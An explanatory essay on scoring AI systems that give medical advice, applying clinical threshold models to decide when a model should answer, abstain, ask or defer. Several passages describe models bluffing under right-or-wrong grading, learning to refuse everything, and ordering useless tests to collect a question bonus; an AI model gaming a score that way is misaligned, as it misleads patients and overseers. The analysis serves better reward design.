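# How to reward AI systems for asking, deferring or answering when errors are costly

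## The choice between answering, asking and handing over

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. An AI system that gives medical advice must decide in each case whether it knows enough to answer. When it does not, it can answer anyway, say that it does not know, ask for the missing information or refer the person to a clinician. Which of these it tends to do depends partly on how its developers scored it in training and testing, because any scoring rule rewards some of these choices more than others. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have assigned numbers to the harm of a mistake and the value of a test to work out when a doctor should treat at once, test first or do neither. Developers can use similar numbers to score a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

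### One patient, four actions

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since the morning and asks whether he should worry. He does not mention that he is 58, that the tightness began while he was climbing stairs, or that he has heart disease. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, examines omissions like these, along with leading questions and displays of emotion.

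The system can *commit*, which means giving a final answer or recommendation based on the information it has. If it tells him to rest and he is having a heart attack, he bears the loss and may die. If he has only strained a muscle and it tells him to call an ambulance, he loses a day and gets a fright, the emergency department has one more patient to see, and his insurer or public health system pays the bill. *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care* (van den Bulk, Petrus and colleagues, 2023), a trial protocol, puts the average cost of a hospital referral for acute chest pain in the Netherlands at €1,580. It puts a visit to a general practitioner at about €73, including a fingerstick test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

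The chatbot can *abstain*, which means ending without an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". This costs the operator almost nothing. The man has lost a few minutes and knows no more than before, so he may stay at home with a heart attack or go to hospital with a sore muscle. Either mistake has consequences that the chatbot's developers may never see.

It can *inquire*, by asking a question or ordering a test before it decides. In the trial that van den Bulk and colleagues describe, Dutch general practitioners use a five-item score for chest pain. A chatbot could ask the man about every item in writing: his age and sex, any history of vascular disease, whether he thinks the pain comes from his heart, whether exercise makes it worse, and whether pressing on the chest brings it on. Such questions can help a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites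 a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the finally accepted one in 66 of 80 new patients. But questions take time, which the patient may not have if his heart muscle is dying, and tests also take a clinician's time and cost money. The benchmark in *EvoClinician* (2026), a paper on multi-turn diagnosis, puts these on one scale. Each turn adds a base amount for time and clinician effort, and each test adds its own amount, all in normalized units because bills vary between settings and countries.

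Finally, it can *defer*, or hand the decision to a person or another system. Deferring takes the clinician's time and costs the payer fees, and the patient gets a judgement that is only as good as the clinician's. Dutch general practitioners refer 40–70% of patients with chest pain to hospital. Even so, doctors initially miss 8–19% of acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them), according to *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* (Melessen, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2026). A fair penalty for deferring therefore has to include the errors of the person who takes over. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the expert's own error plus the cost of asking the expert.

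Much of the research on cautious AI lets the model only answer or abstain. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that "abstain" then covers two different situations. In one, another fact about the patient could resolve the doubt, so it makes sense to get it, and in the other, the case needs a clinician. Their experiments therefore let a model diagnose, request one more item from the patient's record, or hand the case to a clinician.

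Asking also differs from the other three actions because it does not end the case. After the user replies, the system chooses among the same four options again with more information. The value of a question therefore depends on what the system would have done without the reply and what it will do with it, and comparing the two requires some estimate of probability.

### Probabilities, tests and stakes

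Before the man answers anything, the system can go only by the *prior probability*, which is how often people like him have the disease. This depends heavily on which group he is compared with. Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues (2015), in *Causes of chest pain in primary care*, reviewed studies from general practice and found that acute coronary syndrome caused 1.5–3.6% of chest pain, while chest wall problems caused 24.5–49.8%. Van den Bulk and colleagues put acute coronary syndrome at 4–7%, also in general practice, and at 10–20% among the patients general practitioners refer. People who write to a chatbot are a different group, and none of these figures describes them.

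A test result changes the prior probability of disease by an amount that depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay* (Gilman, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a portable troponin test on blood from 704 British ambulance patients with suspected heart attacks, of whom 89 (12.6%) had one. At the usual cut-off, the test was positive in 72 of those 89, a sensitivity of 80.9%, and negative in 547 of the other 615, a specificity of 88.9%. With the 68 false alarms, 140 patients tested positive, of whom 72 had a heart attack. A positive result therefore raised a patient's probability of a heart attack from 12.6% to 51.4%, and a negative result lowered it to 3.0%.

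This step is Bayesian updating. For a prior *p* the general rule is

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

With a prior of 3%, which is closer to general practice, the same positive result raises the probability to only about 18%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.7%. This assumes that the test performs equally well there, and Melessen and colleagues caution that findings from emergency departments may not carry over. Questions work the same way. "Does it get worse on the stairs?" also has a sensitivity and a specificity, though they are usually lower than a blood test's.

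Choosing an action requires *utilities*, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is, as well as probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that sending a healthy man to hospital has a utility of −1, keeping a man with a heart attack at home has a utility of −20, and the other outcomes have a utility of 0. If the probability of a heart attack is 3%, staying at home has an expected utility of 0.03 × −20 = −0.6 and going to hospital has one of 0.97 × −1 = −0.97, so staying at home is the better advice. If a positive test raises the probability to 18%, the expected utilities are about −3.6 for staying and −0.8 for going, so going is better. How much a test is worth for a decision is called its *value of information*, which is zero if no result could change the advice,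 however much the doctor learns from it.

Gilman and colleagues also tested a much lower cut-off, which they picked after seeing the data. It missed 1 heart attack instead of 17 but raised 321 false alarms instead of 68. If a miss counts as 20 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the lower cut-off is better, with a total of 341 units across the 704 patients instead of 408. If a miss counts as 10 units, it is worse, with 331 instead of 238. The two cut-offs break even at about 16 false alarms for each additional heart attack caught. Anyone choosing between them is therefore judging whether a miss is worse than about 16 false alarms, even if the choice seems purely technical to them.

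This arithmetic assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing is true. If a system gives each of a hundred patients a 10% chance of a heart attack, about ten should turn out to have one. Gilman and colleagues also applied T-MACS, a decision aid that computes the probability of a heart attack from symptoms, the heart tracing and troponin. Of the 55 patients in its top band, which is for probabilities of 95% or more, only 46 (83.6%) had a heart attack, perhaps partly because the paramedics had recorded the heart tracing in a simplified way. Good calibration is also not enough by itself. A system that gave each of the 704 patients a 12.6% chance, the rate in the whole group, would be perfectly calibrated on that group but wouldn't help distinguish one patient from another.

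### What a reward specification does

Developers train and grade a model using scores. The *reward specification* is the rule that computes a score from what the model did and how the case turned out. In effect, it sets the relative value of the four actions, whether or not whoever wrote it intended that.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, specify a full reward for asking questions and then acting. Their model talks to a simulated patient, for instance one with chest pain, and may request findings one at a time before it chooses a clinical action. A table gives the utility of each action for each true state of the patient, and each question subtracts 0.03 from the score. A model that asks three questions and then takes an action worth 0.90 scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. A fourth question is worth asking only if it raises the expected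 utility of the final action by more than 0.03. Murphy and Saenz chose these figures by hand for the experiment and do not offer them as estimates of real clinical outcomes.

In training, such scores are used to change the model through reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. The model learns from the scores, so nobody has to show it a correct response. In group-based training, which Murphy and Saenz use with eight responses per case, the algorithm compares each response's score with the group's average for that prompt.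 Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that case, and a useful question isn't reinforced if none of the eight responses includes it.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are the second place where a reward specification acts. A benchmark can matter without changing the model's parameters, because developers work to improve their scores on it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, none specifically medical, and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". They point out that a request for clarification also scores 0. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of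 being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher even at *p* = 0.01.

Suppose group-based training uses this grading, and of eight responses to the patient's message, two name the true cause of the pain, five name a wrong one and one asks whether the pain comes on with effort. The two correct guesses score 1 and the other six responses score 0, so the average is 0.25. The correct guesses are 0.75 above the average, while the question and the five errors are all 0.25 below it. The algorithm therefore pushes the model away from the question as much as from the errors, even though the man's reply might have settled the matter. A response that sent him to a doctor would also score 0 on a test that required a diagnosis. Taking points off for wrong answers separates errors from abstentions, but on its own it still gives a question no more credit than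 an abstention.

Letting the conversation continue after the question and grading only the final answer creates the opposite distortion. The model never loses points for asking every question it can think of, even though the man with the tight chest has to wait while it asks.

The third place is the model's instructions at deployment. Nobody grades the conversation with the patient as it happens, but an operator can tell the model how much weight to give each kind of error. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, do this for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Their prompts specify a *cost ratio*, how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. They see no universally correct ratio, because a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer may reasonably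 want different ones. If the prompt leaves the ratio out, the model's referrals still imply a trade-off between the two errors, but nobody has chosen it.

OpenAI says it is working to make its models better at asking for missing context and recognizing when someone may need professional care, and that physicians write the scoring rubrics for its health evaluations. Its announcement gives no relative value for a good question and a good answer. Murphy and Saenz do give one, and a small change to it has a large effect. With a penalty of 0.03 per question, three questions subtract a tenth of the 0.90 reward for the right action. With a penalty of 0.30, they subtract all of it, and a model trained with that penalty would do better to guess whenever a guess had any positive expected utility.

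## The penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for none

When the system has no more questions to ask or tests to order, the penalty for a mistake determines how sure it should be before it answers. Doctors face a similar decision when they must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how high the probability of disease has to be to justify treatment.

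### The treatment threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. It starts from four outcomes, each with its own utility: *U*₁ if a sick patient gets the treatment, *U*₂ if a healthy one gets it, *U*₃ if a sick patient goes without and *U*₄ if a healthy one does. For a probability of disease *p*, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{treat}) = pU_1 + (1-p)U_2, \qquad EU(\text{not treat}) = pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$$

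The benefit of treating the sick is *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃, and the harm of treating the well is *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. Subtracting one expected utility from the other shows that treatment gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. This is zero at

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B} = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

which is the *treatment threshold*. Above it the doctor should treat, and below it she should not.

In the chest pain example, where "treatment" means going to hospital, the earlier utilities of −20 for a heart attack at home and −1 for a needless trip give *B* = 20 and *H* = 1. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is why staying at home was better at 3% and going was better at 18%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 9.1%, and a man with a 7% chance of a heart attack should stay at home instead of going.

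Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own values to the formula. Say, for illustration, that a disease seriously harms 40% of untreated patients, that treatment halves this risk, and that treatment itself seriously harms 2%. The threshold is then 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 10%. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease should accept treatment only above 20%. (Doctors often act at quite different probabilities from the calculated ones, which is the subject of a later section.)

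The formula also requires the probabilities and utilities to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot. The risk of the clot is then counted twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm of leaving it untreated. They instead assume that the underlying condition is certain and calculate how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. With the same illustrative figures, treatment is worthwhile once that risk exceeds 0.02 / 0.5 = 4%.

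### The same rule for answers

Now let a model have a best candidate answer, which is right with probability *p*. The reward specification gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off an error penalty λ for a wrong one and gives an abstention credit *a* for "I don't know". Answering has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), or (1 + λ)*p* − λ. This is more than *a* only if

$$p > \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

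The rule is the treatment threshold with answering in place of treating and a correct candidate in place of a sick patient. Compared with abstaining, answering gains *B* = 1 − *a* if the candidate is right and loses *H* = λ + *a* if it is wrong. Substituting these into *H*/(*H* + *B*) gives the same expression.

When *a* = 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it as the standard for a rational agent but also show that training on these scores can teach a model to refuse everything.

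| Error penalty λ | Threshold, *a* = 0 | Threshold, *a* = 0.25 | Threshold, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.95 |

A credit raises the threshold by *a*/(1 + λ), so it has most effect when the penalty is small. It can also have the same effect as a larger penalty. A λ of 1 with a credit of 0.5 gives the same threshold as a λ of 3 with no credit. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the first rule's scores (1, −1 and 0.5) and doubling the results gives the second rule's scores (1, −3 and 0), so any set of models would finish in the same order under both. At a credit of 1, answering never scores higher than abstaining, however sure the model is.

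Suppose a calibrated model takes a test of 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer on 40 of them, 70% sure on 30 and 20% sure on the other 30. With no penalty, it should answer everything, and it scores 65. With λ = 1, it should skip the questions on which it is 20% sure, which gives it 48 points, compared with 30 for answering everything. With λ = 3, it should answer only the 40 questions it is surest of, for 32 points. Also skipping the 70% questions avoids 9 wrong answers but loses 21 right ones. With λ = 9, it should still answer those 40, and it scores 20.

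All this assumes the model is calibrated. If it were right on only 85% of the questions on which it claims 95%, it would lose 20 points by answering those 40 with λ = 9, instead of earning 20. A developer could also count the danger twice, the mistake Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about, by training a model to report lower probabilities on dangerous topics and then raising λ for those topics too.

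### What benchmarks charge for a mistake

Most benchmarks set both λ and *a* to zero, which makes the threshold zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than no answer. Kalai and colleagues found nine that grade this way, including two multiple-choice exams, GPQA in the sciences and MMLU-Pro in 14 subject areas, and SWE-bench, where a software fix either passes its tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but Kalai and colleagues think that even there "I don't know" may score below a passable response with invented facts in it. A language model used as a grader may also mark some bluffs as correct, which rewards guessing further. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more specialized tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements) will help much, since a model that does well on those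 would still score lower than one that guesses on all the other benchmarks.

Their proposal is to change the main benchmarks and tell the model the rule. Each question would come with a *confidence target* *t* and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t* and solving for λ gives the penalty that makes this the best policy:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

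Some exams for people have worked similarly, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

Kalai and colleagues list three natural targets, and for one of them their September 2025 text has the wrong penalty. It correctly gives 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9, but for 0.75 it prints 2, where the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 has a threshold of two thirds. A model that is 70% sure would then expect to gain 0.1 points by answering, although the instructions tell it to abstain, while with the correct penalty of 3 it would expect to lose 0.2. Anyone building a benchmark from the paper should use the formula. (There is another slip nearby. They write that the ideal model abstains when its probability of being right is greater than the target, and they must mean smaller.)

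If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a bold model does best under a small penalty and a cautious model under a large one, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. Stating the penalty in the instructions lets a single model adapt to each value, so it can be the best at all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this property *behavioral calibration*. Evaluators can test for it by comparing a model's accuracy and errors across penalties, without requiring the model to report a probability.

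They concede that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but think this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. The targets could then be somewhat arbitrary, or even random. That seems reasonable for a general leaderboard, which exists to compare models. It is much less satisfactory for a system that advises patients, where the harm is the reason for having a penalty.

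One prominent benchmark does penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, one of them health. The model has to answer from memory, without search or other tools. If *c* answers are right and *i* are wrong out of *N* questions, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{N}$$

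This amounts to λ = 1 and *a* = 0, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. An answer that is nearly right but not precise enough scores 0, the same as no answer. According to the prompt, admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but the prompt doesn't give the penalty. The threshold could therefore be 50% or 90% based on the prompt alone, which is the ambiguity Kalai and colleagues want to avoid.

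Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch, three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to about half of the questions. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues count this as a limitation and suggest cutting the penalty to 0.5 in a later version, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third. But the ranking may be correct, because if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of those models were worse than no model on these questions.

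Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led this version with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score means it got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which, together with its score, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

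Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon made far fewer mistakes, so which model scores higher depends on λ. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59. The scores are equal at a λ of about 0.5. At λ = 9, the same answers would give Carbon about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. That probably overstates the difference, since the prompt didn't state the penalty and Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often if it had.

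The hallucination rate isn't a safe measure by itself either, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the weights in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. These weights also penalize wrong answers, by an amount that varies with how much the model knows. For a model that gets 60% right and almost nothing wrong, another wrong answer lowers the score about 1.25 times as much as another right one raises it. For a similar model that gets 36% right, the ratio is about 0.8.

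### Hedged answers

A model can also answer and add that it isn't sure. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

A ranking without numbers doesn't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should give it, with or without a hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. A hedged answer then beats giving no answer above a probability of 59%, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above 87%. If a hedged right answer instead scores 0.9 and a hedged wrong one −0.1, the ranking is the same, but the thresholds become 10% and about 97%.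 OpenAI also asked for more caution where an error could do serious harm, but again gave no figure.

The examples in that version rate some abstentions as poor responses. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the pill's name. OpenAI marks both a guess of ibuprofen and "I can't answer that" as violations. The ranking doesn't include asking a question, although that is the right response in this example.

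OpenAI has since replaced this version. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed guidance for models that predate the reasoning models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

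### Where the analogy with treatment fails

In Pauker and Kassirer's model, doing nothing has two utilities, one for a sick patient and one for a healthy patient. In the answer rule, abstaining has the same value, *a*, whatever is wrong with the person asking. Jackson and colleagues say that a model that always abstains has no benefit and no negative impact. That may be true for a trivia question, but the man with the tight chest could be harmed by getting no answer.

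Suppose his chance of a heart attack is 18%. With the earlier utilities, staying at home is worth −3.6 and going to hospital about −0.8. If the chatbot says "I don't know", he still has to do one or the other. If there is a 70% chance that he stays at home, the abstention is worth 0.7 × −3.6 + 0.3 × −0.8, or about −2.8. Whatever that chance is, the value can't be higher than −0.8, so abstaining can't beat advising him to go to hospital unless he then does something else, such as phoning a doctor, or knows something the chatbot doesn't and chooses better because of it.

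The right abstention credit therefore depends on what people do after the system declines to answer. It could reasonably be positive if a nurse follows up every "I don't know", but it should be negative if the man is alone at night. With λ = 3, a credit of −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.625. A developer can still fix abstention at zero, because only differences between scores matter, but then the reward for each right answer has to match the harm it prevents, instead of being a flat one point. On the earlier scale, the system would get 20 for sending a man with a heart attack to hospital and at most 1 for telling a healthy man to stay at home.

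Another problem with a single λ is that it penalizes every mistake equally. Suppose two patients have chest pain, and the model assigns each an 80% probability of a strained muscle. The remaining 20% is acid reflux for patient A and a heart attack for patient B. Missing the reflux might carry a penalty of 0.2, since patient A would go without an antacid for a few days, while missing the heart attack might carry a penalty of 20.

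| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a strained muscle | 80% | 80% |
| What else it could be (20%) | Acid reflux | Heart attack |
| Expected score of answering "strained muscle", λ = 3 for any error | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |
| Expected score with separate penalties | 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 |

With λ = 3, the model maximizes its expected score by telling both patients that they have strained a muscle, which is good advice for A but could kill B. Raising λ to 9 doesn't solve this. The expected score of that answer falls to −1 for both patients, so the model does better by saying "I don't know". A then loses a useful answer, and B still isn't told to go to hospital, even though his 20% chance of a heart attack is well above the 4.8% threshold for going.

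No other value of λ would help B. Naming the heart attack has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8λ, which is always below the 0.8 − 0.2λ for naming the strain. A uniform penalty can make a model stop answering, but it can never make a less likely, more dangerous diagnosis the best answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors of different magnitude, but it is, as they argue, a practical improvement on right-or-wrong grading.

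For medical advice, it would be better to score what the patient should do, with a separate value for each action under each true condition, as Murphy and Saenz do in their table of utilities. "Go to hospital now" is then also an answer that can be right or wrong. It gains 20 if the man is having a heart attack and loses 1 if he isn't, so its penalty λ is 0.05 on the scale where a right answer earns 1. A penalty of 1, the lowest that Kalai and colleagues suggest, would mean sending him only if a heart attack was more likely than not.

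## When one more test is worth its cost

A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can often order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower one, the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher one, the *test-treatment threshold*, she should treat without testing. If it is between the two, she should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

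### Deriving the two thresholds

Suppose a patient with a cough and a fever may have bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can cure. The outcome scores 100 if he has no pneumonia and takes nothing, 90 if he takes antibiotics, whether or not he has pneumonia, and 0 if he has pneumonia and takes nothing. Treating a sick patient then gains *B* = 90, treating a healthy one loses *H* = 10, and the treatment threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 10%. The scores are invented, but the threshold is plausible. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, suggests that it may be below 10% for antibiotics against pneumonia.

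Suppose the test has a sensitivity *Se* of 0.9 and a specificity *Sp* of 0.8. Testing causes a loss of *k* = 1 on the same scale, a tenth of the harm of needless antibiotics. This loss includes everything the patient and the payer give up by testing, such as money, time and any risk from the test itself.

If the doctor tests everyone and treats those who test positive, the average gain per patient over doing nothing is

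$$p \cdot Se \cdot B - (1-p)(1-Sp)H - k$$

The sick patients whom the test detects gain *B*, the healthy patients with false alarms lose *H*, and everyone pays *k*. Setting the expression to zero and solving for *p* gives the testing threshold:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)H + k}{(1-Sp)H + Se \cdot B} = \frac{2+1}{2+81} \approx 3.6\%$$

Compared with treating everyone, testing spares the healthy patients who test negative the harm of antibiotics, but the sick patients who test negative miss the benefit. The average gain over treating everyone is (1 − *p*)*Sp*·*H* − *p*(1 − *Se*)*B* − *k*, which is zero at the test-treatment threshold:

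$$p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{Sp \cdot H - k}{Sp \cdot H + (1-Se)B} = \frac{8-1}{8+9} \approx 41.2\%$$

So a patient with a 2% chance of pneumonia should go home, one with a 20% chance should have the test, and one with a 50% chance should start antibiotics at once.

If the test were free, the thresholds would be 2.4% and 47.1%. At 2.4%, a positive result raises the probability to exactly 10%, and at 47.1%, a negative result lowers it to exactly 10%. Outside that range, no result can change what the doctor does, and *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises against testing. The primer's example is a man with chest pain typical of angina, which gives him about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would treat him at 76% anyway, so they have no diagnostic reason to order the test.

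A test can cost too much even if its result could change the decision. If the chance of pneumonia is 3%, a positive result would raise it to 12% and justify antibiotics. But the test costs 1 and improves the decision by only 0.49 on average.

### What the test is worth

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of pneumonia. Treating all of them gains 9,000 for the 100 who are sick and loses 9,000 for the 900 who aren't, so it is no better than treating none. Treating only those who test positive gains 8,100 for the 90 sick patients the test detects and loses 1,800 for the 180 healthy patients it wrongly flags. The net gain is 6,300, or 6.3 per patient before the cost of the test. A perfect test would gain 9 per patient, which is the value of perfect information.

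| Probability of disease | Value of perfect information | Value of this test before its cost | Value after its cost | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 3% | 2.7 | 0.49 | −0.51 | Do nothing |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.15 | 1.15 | Test |
| 10% | 9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | Test |
| 20% | 8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | Test |
| 45% | 5.5 | 0.35 | −0.65 | Treat |
| 60% | 4 | 0 | −1 | Treat |

Both kinds of information are worth most at the treatment threshold. The value of the test at that point is

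$$(Se + Sp - 1) \times \frac{BH}{B+H} = 0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$$

The fraction is the value of perfect information at the threshold, and the bracket is the share of that value this test provides. A coin toss, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, provides none. As *k* rises, the two thresholds move closer together until they meet at 10% when *k* = 6.3. If *k* is higher than 6.3, no patient should have the test.

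Uncertainty about the diagnosis is a poor guide to how much a test is worth. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 50% is about as unsure as she can be. The test would raise that to 82% or lower it to 11%, but it would be worthless because she should prescribe antibiotics in both cases. The test is worth the most when she puts the chance at 10%, even though she is then fairly confident that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

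The same formulas apply to the man with the tight chest. If a missed heart attack again counts as 20 and a needless hospital trip as 1, the portable troponin test at its usual cut-off is worth at most two thirds of a needless trip. At the Dutch prices given earlier, it costs about a twentieth of one, so it is worth doing when the probability of a heart attack is between about 1% and 18%. At 3%, he should have the test, although staying at home was the better advice without one.

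That calculation treats the bill as the only harm of a needless trip and ignores the time he loses by going for a test first. Delay does most harm to a man who is having a heart attack, so it doesn't fit into *k*, which every patient pays. It is better to reduce the benefit for the heart attacks that the test finds, since those men reach hospital later than they would have without the test.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* also warns that a test may be less sensitive early in a disease, when there is less to detect, so a sensitivity measured on very ill patients may be too high for other patients. And the doctor has to supply the prior probability, which, according to the primer, is largely guesswork in practice. Eraker, Eeckhoudt, Vanbutsele and colleagues, in *To test or not to test* (1986), offered physicians a microcomputer program to calculate the thresholds, but a program can't correct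 a bad guess. If a doctor believes a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is 20%, she will treat at once and forgo the 3.6 points that testing would have gained.

### What a reward should charge or pay for a question

Dividing everything in the example by 90 puts it on the scale where a right answer earns 1. Treating a sick patient now gains 1, treating a healthy one loses 0.11, and the test really costs 0.011. Its highest possible value is 0.07. The fee that the reward specification charges determines which patients a model should test:

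| Fee per test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| 0.011 (the true cost) | 3.6% | 41.2% |
| 0.03 | 5.7% | 31.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| 0.07 | 10% | 10% |

If the fee is above 0.07, which is small beside a reward of 1, the test is never worth ordering. A model trained with a fee of 0.10 would do best never to order it, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model can't recognize when it needs more information. Murphy and Saenz charge 0.03 per question in their own experiment, which uses different utilities. Here, even that fee would rule out the test for patients between 3.6% and 5.7% and between 31.2% and 41.2%.

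A flat fee also causes problems when the stakes differ between cases. A milder illness with *B* = 9 and *H* = 1 would still have a treatment threshold of 10%, but the same test would be worth at most 0.63, so nobody should have it at its true cost of 1. If a benchmark gives one point for the right treatment of either illness, the true cost of the test is 0.011 points for pneumonia and 0.11 for the milder illness. A single fee of 0.05 would discourage worthwhile tests for pneumonia and encourage wasteful ones for the milder illness. The developer can avoid this by giving more points for right decisions in serious cases, or by lowering the fee in those cases.

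Suppose instead that a model asks too little and its developer adds a bonus of 0.02 for ordering the test. On the original scale that is 1.8, which more than covers the cost of 1. The model now gains 0.8 by testing any patient at all, because it is free to ignore the result. Take someone with a 60% chance of pneumonia. A negative result lowers this to 16%, which is still above the treatment threshold, so he gets antibiotics either way. The test has cost him 1 and done nothing for him, but it has raised the model's score. Any bonus larger than the fee has this effect, however small the difference. (Putting a negative *k* into the threshold formulas gives the wrong answer here, since they assume that the doctor acts on the result.)

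The right credit for a question is its expected effect on the decision. If the case continues to a final decision and the reward scores that decision by its consequences, the score already includes this effect. The developer then only has to subtract the true cost of asking, because any extra credit would count the benefit twice. For example, at a 43% chance of pneumonia, the test improves the decision by 0.69 and costs 1, so the model should skip it. If the benefit were counted twice, it would come to 1.38, and the test would wrongly appear to be worth its cost.

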